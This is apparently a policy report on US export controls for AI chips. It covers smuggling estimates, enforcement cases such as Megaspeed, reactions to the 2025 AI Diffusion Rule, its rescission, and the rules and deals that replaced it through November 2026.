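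The other method started with sales by dealers in China, where selling smuggled chips is not illegal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

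Other researchers had made similar estimates. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) covers 2024 alone, while an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to count everything through 2025:

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
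| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk's estimate started from CNAS's, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method and several of its assumptions for the dealer calculation. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips per dealer, all three estimates are off in the same direction. The case list is better evidence that smuggling is large, although courts have not yet tested most of its allegations.

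CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China has long smuggled American technology, and that this has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Prosecutors have since become more active. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies and false paperwork.

In the largest case that Epoch AI lists, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to another company, which passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, this company had far too little space to store or use the servers it was buying. Anyone who visited its premises could have noticed this. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company, but prosecutors didn't make the allegations public until much later.

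BIS has few people to make such visits. Export control officers posted at American embassies and consulates do most of its checks abroad, and there were only about a dozen of them worldwide in 2024. One officer may cover many countries and every kind of controlled product.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company, founded in 2023, with data centres in Malaysia. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia visited its sites and catalogued servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, most of them newer and faster than the H100.

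A gap like this does not prove smuggling, since some chips could have been in warehouses or in transit. Epoch AI's model also allows that none may have gone to China. But Nvidia's visits gave investigators a specific discrepancy to explain, and the twice-yearly accounts in Supplement No. 10 were meant to do the same.

Acting on such concerns took much longer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Commerce began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation, while Senator Maria Cantwell challenged Commerce's handling of the case. The inquiry has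 lasted about two years, but an operator needs only weeks to train a controlled model.

The case also supports the AI Diffusion Rule in one respect. Before 2025, most companies in Singapore or Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence. Under the rule, a company buying as many chips as Megaspeed would have needed validated status, and officials would have examined its owners and customers before the largest shipments left.

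### Checking location from a distance

Location checks could replace some visits. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply, which only that chip can produce because it requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China.

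Supplement No. 10 did not require such checks. They were still voluntary at the start of 2026, when Nvidia had developed software that customers could choose to install but a smuggler would not. Late that year, investigators were still relying on inventories. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that in November the two countries stepped up their investigations, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and another firm under scrutiny announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. A month earlier, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on buyers.

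Compulsory location checks would make a missing chip much easier to notice. They would not show whether a chip in Johor was serving customers or training a controlled model, because its response to the check would be the same in either case.

### Whether approval in advance deters cheating

A validated operator has more to lose by cheating than a buyer with an ordinary licence. It has spent months on its application, built guarded data halls to American specifications and perhaps replaced its Chinese equipment, and it expects its chip allowance to grow eightfold by 2027. The ordinary buyer risks little beyond the next shipment, because a smuggler who loses a licence can register another shell company and try again.

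This is a good argument for advance approval, and it probably holds for smuggling, but it depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator would lose $2 billion in future profit if BIS revoked its status. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught selling chips to China, the expected loss is $1 billion, and few deals would be worth it. If it has a 2 per cent chance of getting caught training a forbidden model, the expected loss is $40 million, and a valuable model could easily earn more than that. A larger penalty therefore cannot do much to enforce a promise if nobody can check whether it is being kept.

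Approving an operator once for many shipments also increases the harm a single mistake can do. Under case-by-case licensing, officials review the buyer again before each licensed shipment. A dishonest operator that has been approved can receive tens of thousands of chips before its first audit.

A smuggler could also have used the small-order exception to avoid seeking approval. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the exception would have let each shell company import more than $42 million worth of chips a year based on its own certificate. Officials might have spotted a cluster of new companies with similar owners in the exporters' advance notices, if they had enough staff to look.

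### Losing approval

If an operator broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it further licences and pursue other penalties under US law. The operator would then stop receiving new chips, so it could find it hard to replace broken ones, and its data centre would gradually fall behind those of its competitors.

If BIS revoked a company's status, the chips already installed would keep working. Supplement No. 10 gave BIS no right to demand them back, although the United States has such a right over nuclear equipment under its agreement with the United Arab Emirates. A company that lost its status with 100,000 H100s in place could still perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and it would still have any model it had already trained. The threat of revocation is therefore strongest while a company is waiting for most of its chips, and weakens as they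 arrive.

BIS has revoked validated status before, in an older programme for chip factories. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (September 2025) removed plants belonging to Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, with effect from 31 December. BIS cited a decision by the review committee, but no breach. The plants could stay open and keep their machines, but their suppliers would need licences again, and BIS expected about 1,000 extra applications a year.

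This precedent both strengthens and weakens the Malaysian company's incentive to comply. It shows that the US government is willing to withdraw approval from large firms, including those of an ally. But if a company can lose its status without breaking any rules, it gains less by following them.

The penalty for a breach would fall first on the company. Malaysia would lose some investment and jobs, but its country cap would stay the same and other operators could keep their status. That is fair if the company acted alone, but it works badly if the government was behind the breach, for instance by ordering the operator to train a model for the army or by taking over the building. BIS required operators to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but private guards probably could not stop soldiers from taking them.

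The US could punish Malaysia by cancelling their arrangement, but operators that had kept all their promises could then lose their approval too.

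## How governments, companies and researchers received the rule

No Tier 2 government appears to have signed an arrangement under the AI Diffusion Rule in the four months before the Commerce Department dropped the rule. Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission approached American officials, but they wanted the unlimited access that came with Tier 1, and the rule included no way for them to earn it.

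### Who knew in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes the rule as the result of a broad process among US government departments. Officials briefed the public online on 15 January, two days after the rule took effect, according to BIS's *Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

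Some outsiders had learned enough about the rule to object before the announcement. Harithas notes that Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, published critical blog posts on 19 December and 5 January. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that they had already shared their concerns with the Biden administration.

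Poland's digital ministry said that nobody had consulted it about the rule, and the minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that the US government had not told Poland about the decision, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025).

American critics also complained about the process. DigiTimes reported accusations that officials had drafted the rule in secrecy, without input from Congress or American companies. Xinhua's *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Restrictions on AI Exports* (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry had repeated similar complaints from US industry about haste and too little discussion. "Secrecy" is a little strong, since Oracle was attacking the plans a month before publication, but a company relying on press reports and rumours cannot comment on details such as the wording of a certificate or the size of a cap.

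On 19 February, a European Commission official told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice" of countries. Talks were on hold because the new administration had not yet settled its AI policy, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*.

### Governments ask for a better rank

Gawkowski, who is also a deputy prime minister, called the decision incomprehensible and said it showed that the US did not understand it had a loyal ally. His deputy at the ministry, Dariusz Standerski, acknowledged that the limits might not halt Polish AI work in the short term and was more worried about later years. The US promised Poland consultations at political and technical levels.

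Poland then lobbied the new administration. Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February, according to a news report reposted by Froggyweb. Standerski said in March that there was "a big chance" of a move to Tier 1. PTI, a society of Polish computing professionals, had asked for the same move in its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025). The letter cites Poland's purchases of American weapons, its part in the missions in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its role on NATO's eastern flank, but offers no new controls on chips.

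The European Commission asked for unlimited AI chip sales to the whole EU. Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". MEPs put a question to the Commission and debated it on 11 February. They complained that the rule put member states in different tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

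Swiss Economics Minister Guy Parmelin said his country first had to understand why it was in the second category. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" he asked in an interview quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. In April the government hired the Washington law and lobbying firm Akin Gump to help it win full access. The contract became public because US law requires lobbyists to report such work, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

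India was calmer in public. Government sources said only that they were evaluating the impact, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). An official quoted in Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* said the rule was "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise it through an existing technology partnership with Washington. The size of India's national AI programme supports that assessment, since it was aiming for a little over 10,000 chips, about a fifth of the country cap even if all were H100s.

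Private plans were much larger. An executive at an American chip company told the Carnegie Endowment that India would soon exceed its cap, partly because new AI services needed newer chips, and the cap allowed only about 17,000 of those. According to Carnegie, the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres and model development there, both of which were goals of TRUST, a US-India technology initiative.

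The Gulf states had less reason to protest, since they had needed licences before the rule and could now get some chips without them. Harithas expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clarity. The country had spent months negotiating a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had a memorandum of understanding with Washington that predated the rule.

Official protests were more closely related to a country's status as an ally under the rule than to the number of chips it stood to lose. Malaysia probably stood to lose the most computing power, but the most public protests seem to have come from Europe. Poland planned far less data centre capacity than Malaysia, but it had expected to be on the list of trusted allies.

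The rule left the controls on China unchanged, and Chinese officials spoke mainly on behalf of other countries. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Guo called AI "humanity's common asset" and accused the United States of splitting the world into tiers to stop developing countries from making progress. The commerce ministry objected that the rule interfered with other countries' normal trade with China. The rule did interfere with that trade, since data centre operators that wanted validated status had to stop depending on certain Chinese equipment.

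### Companies and their interests

Nvidia, which designed most of the chips the rule covered, called it "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. Oracle said the rule would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Both companies stood to lose sales, and Oracle's plans for Malaysia far exceeded the rule's limit.

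Microsoft's interest in changing the rule was less obvious, because the percentage limits already suited the largest cloud companies. SemiAnalysis included the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the title of its report on the rule. Microsoft urged the Trump administration to ease the restrictions for a group of US allies, and its president, Brad Smith, argued in a February 2025 blog post for dropping the numerical limits and keeping the security standards. Microsoft could meet those standards more easily than most of its rivals, so this change would have suited it better than the original rule.

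The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, accepted in its comments to BIS that export controls are an important tool for national security. Its members already faced controls on China and objected to extending them to the rest of the world. In the same month, seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urging the administration to withdraw the rule.

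OpenAI took a middle position. In its March 2025 proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan, it favoured keeping three tiers but opening Tier 1 to more countries that committed themselves to "democratic AI". This would have given Poland and Switzerland roughly what they were asking for.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the best-known corporate supporter. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the administration to preserve and strengthen it. The company wanted a lower limit on orders without a licence, which would have made it harder for smugglers to split a large purchase among shell companies. It also wanted more money for enforcement and an easier route to extra chips for Tier 2 states with secure data centres.

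Anthropic also had interests at stake. It sells access to closed models, not chips, so lost exports would have cost it little, while the rule would have made it harder for new competitors in most of the world to train similar models. Its argument about smuggling could still be right, and estimates of smuggling published since then make it look stronger.

Philippe Notton, the head of the European chip designer SiPearl, called the controls "very good news" for Europe's own chip industry in Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*. He hoped they would alert policymakers to the need to invest.

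### The public comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 public comments on the rule. The comment period ran until mid-May, and Commerce announced before it closed that it would not enforce the rule. The total does not show how opinion was divided, and a comment from a trade association representing a whole industry counts the same as one from a single professor.

Researchers and think tanks submitted several comments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American companies need their models to spread around the world because the companies learn from how people use them. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester who had led research at a medical AI company, told the Bureau of Industry and Security that controls based on a threshold of 10^26 training operations seemed misguided.

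Other responses focused on the danger of the technology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* starts from the premise that countries that have the most advanced models and can use them widely could gain a significant strategic edge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, went further. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) connects chip controls to a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development and discusses how better algorithms would affect such rules. MIRI published the response on 14 May, a day after Commerce abandoned the rule.

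MIRI's comment is unusual in treating restraint in AI development as a main purpose of export controls. Most supporters and opponents of the rule argued about American leadership, China and trade. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, written for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem.

### Was second-tier status an insult?

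Poles argued that their country had been a loyal ally and had contributed money and soldiers, yet Washington had placed it below other allies on a public list without giving a reason. They could only take this as a judgement on their country's loyalty, they said, and an ally that feels slighted will be less willing to help. Jarosław Królewski, the founder of the Polish AI company Synerise, added that Polish computer scientists often power American AI companies (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2025).

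The defence of the rule is that BIS was judging countries on factors such as the risk of diversion, not on loyalty. A country that sent troops to Iraq could still have weak customs checks. But BIS never said which checks Poland lacked. The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews (2025) that the choice of European states was "baffling" and suggested that Washington might have left out those that were less advanced in AI. Since even an expert had to guess at the criteria, Polish ministers could hardly be expected to read the list as a technical finding about customs.

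Harithas argued more broadly that people accept a powerful country's rules more readily if its benefits seem within reach, even if few will ever get them, and compared this to telling American children that anyone can become president. The rule offered Tier 2 countries no such prospect of reaching the benefits.

Harithas also gave the best reply, which is that offending many countries might be acceptable if the spread of AI is dangerous enough and human-level AI is only two or three years away. This could justify strict limits, but not Washington's refusal to explain them, which brought it very little benefit and caused much of the offence.

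### Did the rule split the European single market?

The rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2, and companies were unsure how sales between the two groups would work. Euronews pointed out that some EU countries have national export controls that differ from the EU's. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that the rule treated both EU members and NATO allies unequally.

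But if national authorities enforce export controls differently, the United States has some reason to treat their countries differently, because smugglers will choose the country with the weakest enforcement. The rule would also have affected users less than the map suggested. A Polish hospital or university could still have rented computing power from a data centre in Germany for almost anything except training a controlled model.

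A Polish company that wanted to build a large data centre would have had grounds for complaint, because a competitor across the border in Germany could skip the security review. Investors would have considered this difference when deciding where to build. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that the rule would also hinder data centres planned by companies from Tier 1. The complaint about the single market is therefore strong on investment but fairly weak on access to AI.

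### Did the paperwork cost more than it was worth?

Harithas argued that the 19 requirements for validated end users would favour large American cloud companies, which already had the staff, monitoring systems and security procedures to meet many of them. A new operator in Tier 2 would have had to build these from nothing, and perhaps replace Chinese network equipment bought for its low price. In *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, the Swiss policy group CH++ also expected many organisations to struggle.

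Buyers could order about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, more than most universities would ever buy, so defenders could argue that small buyers escaped these burdens. But this allowance, like the country cap, would have covered fewer chips as they improved. It would have covered about 450 of Nvidia's GB300s, by Harithas's calculation, and perhaps 217 chips of a 2027 design. As ordinary projects came to use more computing power, more of them would have needed a licence or validated status.

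India's electronics industry worried about delay and uncertainty. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, told The Week that the controls might not matter much at first, but that uncertainty over licences could hurt plans for large projects. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, told Swissinfo that five-year planning is impossible "if you don't even know if your orders will be realised".

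For Switzerland, the wait for approval was a bigger problem than the cap. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100, so the cap would have allowed four more machines of that size by 2027. CH++ thought the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60 per cent of the quota, which would still have left enough chips for almost two machines of that size. The national supercomputing centre had enough chips for the time being and was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the period the cap covered.

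Whether the cost was justified depends on the requirement. Checking who owns a company before it receives tens of thousands of chips costs little compared with the chips, and the Megaspeed case suggests the check would have been worthwhile. Requiring a data centre group to replace the Huawei switches in its older buildings is harder to defend if the new chips are elsewhere.

### Did Washington have the right to ration AI?

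China's foreign ministry made the broadest objection. It argued that AI is useful for nearly everything, so a country that controls access to it also controls other countries' development. It said that no single government should have that power, and that the United States was using it to stay ahead. Many people who distrust the Chinese government could accept these premises.

One reply is that the United States does not owe anyone its chips, and governments routinely refuse to export technology that could help an enemy. Another is that BIS left most uses of AI open, including remote use of American models.

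The first reply is more convincing for a chip made in Arizona than for one made in Taiwan with American tools and sold to Poland. Neither Taiwan nor Poland had agreed to a worldwide rationing system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, but its non-nuclear members signed it. The United States had clear authority under its own law to impose the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had done much less to persuade other governments that the rule was legitimate.

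This objection was less credible coming from China, which has its own interest in selling AI to the countries it was defending. China was also partly complaining on its own behalf, since the spokesperson counted it among what it said were the developing countries Washington was holding back.

### Few people objected to the training limit

The condition that makes the rule resemble a trade of chips for limits on AI development got little attention. The table groups 21 critics by their main complaint.

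| Main complaint | Critics | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or unequal treatment | Polish government, European Commission, MEPs, Parmelin, PTI, Królewski, DIGITALEUROPE, Hmaidi, Harithas, Microsoft, China's foreign ministry | 11 |
| Too few chips, or lost sales | Oracle, CH++, the chip executive in India | 3 |
| Licensing, uncertainty or the reach of American rules | Nvidia, Chandak, Salathé, China's commerce ministry | 4 |
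| Limits on the most advanced models | Kanan, the Cato Institute, Piotr Sankowski | 3 |

Some of these critics would fit in more than one row, and Europeans are overrepresented because so many of them spoke publicly, but the pattern is still clear. Even in the last row, Kanan objected to how BIS measured models, and Cato objected to limits on spreading them.

Only Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, objected directly to being shut out of the most advanced AI. Sankowski, quoted in Small Wars Journal, took the rule to mean that "yellow countries" should forget about developing their own superintelligence and settle for ordinary applications. PISM came close to the same objection when it warned that Tier 2 states might have to import the most advanced models, and Parmelin asked whether Washington wanted to slow Switzerland down.

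The silence about the training limit is not evidence of consent. The limit applied only to validated end users, and few companies in Tier 2 were planning to train a model with 10^26 operations in 2025, so few had reason to study it. The country tiers were easier to notice, since anyone could see that Poland and Germany were in different ones. If the rule had lasted until a Polish or Indian company wanted to train such a model, the objections might have been very different.

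### The reasons for abandoning the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

The last reason is almost the same argument Poland and the European Commission had made. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the decision and repeated the phrase about second-tier status, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*. Companies had already made the complaint about burdens. The claim about innovation came from the American side of the debate, since foreign governments were mostly worried about their own innovation.

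AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, and Morrison Foerster also note that it came amid protests from both. The protests probably contributed to the decision, but the new administration had its own reasons. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler accused its predecessor of imposing "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies on the American people", an objection the Polish and Swiss governments had not raised.

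BIS did not mention the training limit, let alone argue that it was too strict, that it would be impossible to check, or that companies in Malaysia and Brazil should be free to train the most advanced models. It also did not accept the argument that Washington had no right to decide who gets chips. On the same day, it warned companies about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and Kessler promised to share AI with "trusted foreign countries", which Washington would still have to choose.

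## What replaced the tiers

When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement. That spring, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the government's agenda of planned regulations that it would issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). For the next year and a half, the US government mostly dealt with buyers one at a time. It approved chips for Gulf states that had promised to invest in the United States, promoted exports of complete AI systems, recruited partners for a supply chain group and opened a route for selling older chips to China. A general rule followed in November 2026.

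### Chips for investment in the Gulf

On 13 May 2025, while President Trump was in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The same day, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5,000-megawatt AI campus. Under the rule, a national validated end user would have needed about 400 megawatts to run its full allowance of chips for 2027.

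That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. If all 500,000 chips were GB300s, one year's imports would have about 38 times the computing power that the 2025 rule's country cap allowed over three years.

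The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 134,000 H100s by Harithas's conversion. That is somewhat more than the old rule would have allowed each company by then, since a national validated end user could have installed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

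The Gulf states mostly offered money in return. The UAE had announced in March 2025 that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. Pledges of this size are hard to check, because a government can count purchases and investments it would have made anyway.

The White House also said that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This promise is more definite, and it sets a kind of limit, because capacity in the UAE may not exceed the American capacity that the UAE pays for. But the UAE can raise that limit by building more in the United States, so the promise affects where computing power is located without restricting the total.

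The UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips. Commerce made its November approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not specify them in its announcement. G42 had already been cutting ties to Chinese suppliers before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024.

The public announcements contain no limit on the models that G42 or Humain may train. A GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 35,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in 33 days. Under the 2025 rule, G42 would have needed American permission to train a model with that much computation as a validated end user. This freedom is useful to the UAE, where a government-funded institute has released its own Falcon language models since 2023. The UAE gave up uranium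 enrichment in its 2009 nuclear agreement with Washington, but it announced no comparable concession in 2025.

The Gulf deals pass the test of consent better than the tiers did. Saudi and Emirati buyers had needed licences since 2023, and their governments sought a way to get more chips. The buyers still need licences because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier requirements for the country groups that include both states. Each new batch of chips for G42 or Humain therefore depends on another American decision.

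### Exporting complete AI systems

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports programme. The Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to put together "full-stack" AI packages for foreign customers, covering chips and servers, cloud services, data preparation, models, security measures and applications for fields such as medicine or farming. Each group had to name the countries it wanted to sell to. Successful groups would get priority for government help such as loans and guarantees, but would still need to obtain any required export licences.

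The order does not require the buyer's government to limit AI development. Its stated purpose was to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. A buyer might train less because it could get a good American model with the rest of the package, but that would be its own choice, which it could reverse at any time.

The programme also reversed the 2025 rule's approach to models by including them among the goods for sale. Under the rule, BIS had sought to keep the most advanced closed models out of most foreign-owned data centres.

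### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026, and India in February.

The listed members come from more than one of the old tiers. Singapore, Israel, India and the two Gulf states were all in Tier 2. Members declare that they want to protect sensitive technology, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and invest together. The declaration is not a binding treaty, does not promise anyone a specific number of chips, and places no limit on AI training.

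Membership also has not determined how Washington treats a country's buyers. Eleven months after signing, Singapore was on a list of five countries from which the Commerce Department considered chips unusually likely to be diverted to China.

### Older chips for China

The 2025 rule had left China with a presumption of denial for every advanced chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) offered case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, giving Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, which helps with large models. Newer chips such as the GB300 remained far above the limits.

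Under the Federal Register text, an exporter seeking this easier review had to show that the sales would not divert factory capacity needed for American customers, and that the Chinese buyer would screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. A laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before they went to China.

The volume cap limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send up to 300,000 to China, about six times what the country cap would have allowed all licensed buyers in Malaysia combined. Once American customers move on to newer chips and stop buying H200s, the number that Nvidia may send to China stops growing too.

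The United States again charged money for access to the chips and did not require China to limit its AI development. Trump had said in December 2025 that the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales, and in January he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips entering the United States on their way to China. The conditions restrict military users but do not stop a commercial Chinese developer from using its H200s to train the largest model it can.

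### The rule of November 2026

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. This is an odd announcement from the office in charge of export controls, since the rule is its own. US government documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, as the name for AI in general since September 2026, so the rule covers ordinary AI chips and servers, whether or not anyone has built a machine smarter than people.

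The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS invited comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

BIS repealed the three tiers of states, the country caps and the control on model weights. This was a better result for Poland and Switzerland than the promotion to Tier 1 they had lobbied for. Their companies can buy advanced chips without a certificate, a cap or a promise about training, unless they have a Chinese parent or plan to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. An American developer can also store a closed model's weights in a data centre owned by an Indonesian company without the licence the 2025 rule required.

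BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). BIS gave no reason for its treatment of Poland in 2025.

The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. American cloud companies therefore gained a great deal, because the new rule has no equivalent of the old 7 per cent limit on what they could place in a single Tier 2 state.

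Companies from other Tier 1 states could have applied for universal status in 2025, but they are now at a disadvantage to American companies. A French company building in Johor needs a licence for its chips, while Microsoft can build there without one. Local companies also lost the small-order exception.

An exclusion based on the owner's nationality makes some sense as an anti-smuggling measure, because US authorities can investigate and punish an American company much more easily than a Malaysian one. It also favours American companies over their competitors, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

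The most original part of the rule concerns remote access. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy certain chips could still rent them in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position through advisory opinions and says the new rule narrows it without abandoning it.

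BIS did this by regulating chip shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed state or Macau. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips will be used this way, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions.

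Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,831). They would draw a little under one megawatt before cooling, while TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia. A data centre with 40,000 H100s would exceed the threshold by renting out 2 per cent of them to Chinese customers.

BIS anticipated some ways around the threshold:

- An operator cannot split a Chinese customer's work among several buildings that share resources and balance workloads, because BIS counts linked data centres together.
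- A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive may need a licence for the change of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.
- Building the American chips into a foreign-made server does not remove them from the rule, however small a share of the server's value they represent.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product to show a user next. This exemption could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance, but it makes compliance harder to check because an operator that relies on it has to know what its customer is doing with the chips.

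Data centre operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind, and Morrison Foerster call those claims contestable. If BIS now treats the operators as having broken the law, they have a fair complaint, since they could point to published advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Many may still comply because they will need more chips, but the threat would work less well on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

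### What remained of the training limit

A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their advertised speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so if the rule works, a Chinese company will not be able to train a very large model in an unlicensed foreign data centre. It could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would have trouble combining them into one training run. If the operators linked their sites, BIS would count the sites together.

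This limit does not depend on what the customer is building. Apart from an exception for recommender systems, a Chinese company that wants 2,000 H100s to answer users' questions faces the same requirement as one that wants them for training. This burdens the first company, but inspectors don't have to distinguish forbidden training runs from other work, which would have been very difficult under the 2025 rule. They mainly need to know who the customers are and how many chips each one uses. Officials would also have to trace ownership, because a Chinese company could still use a customer with an address in Singapore as a front.

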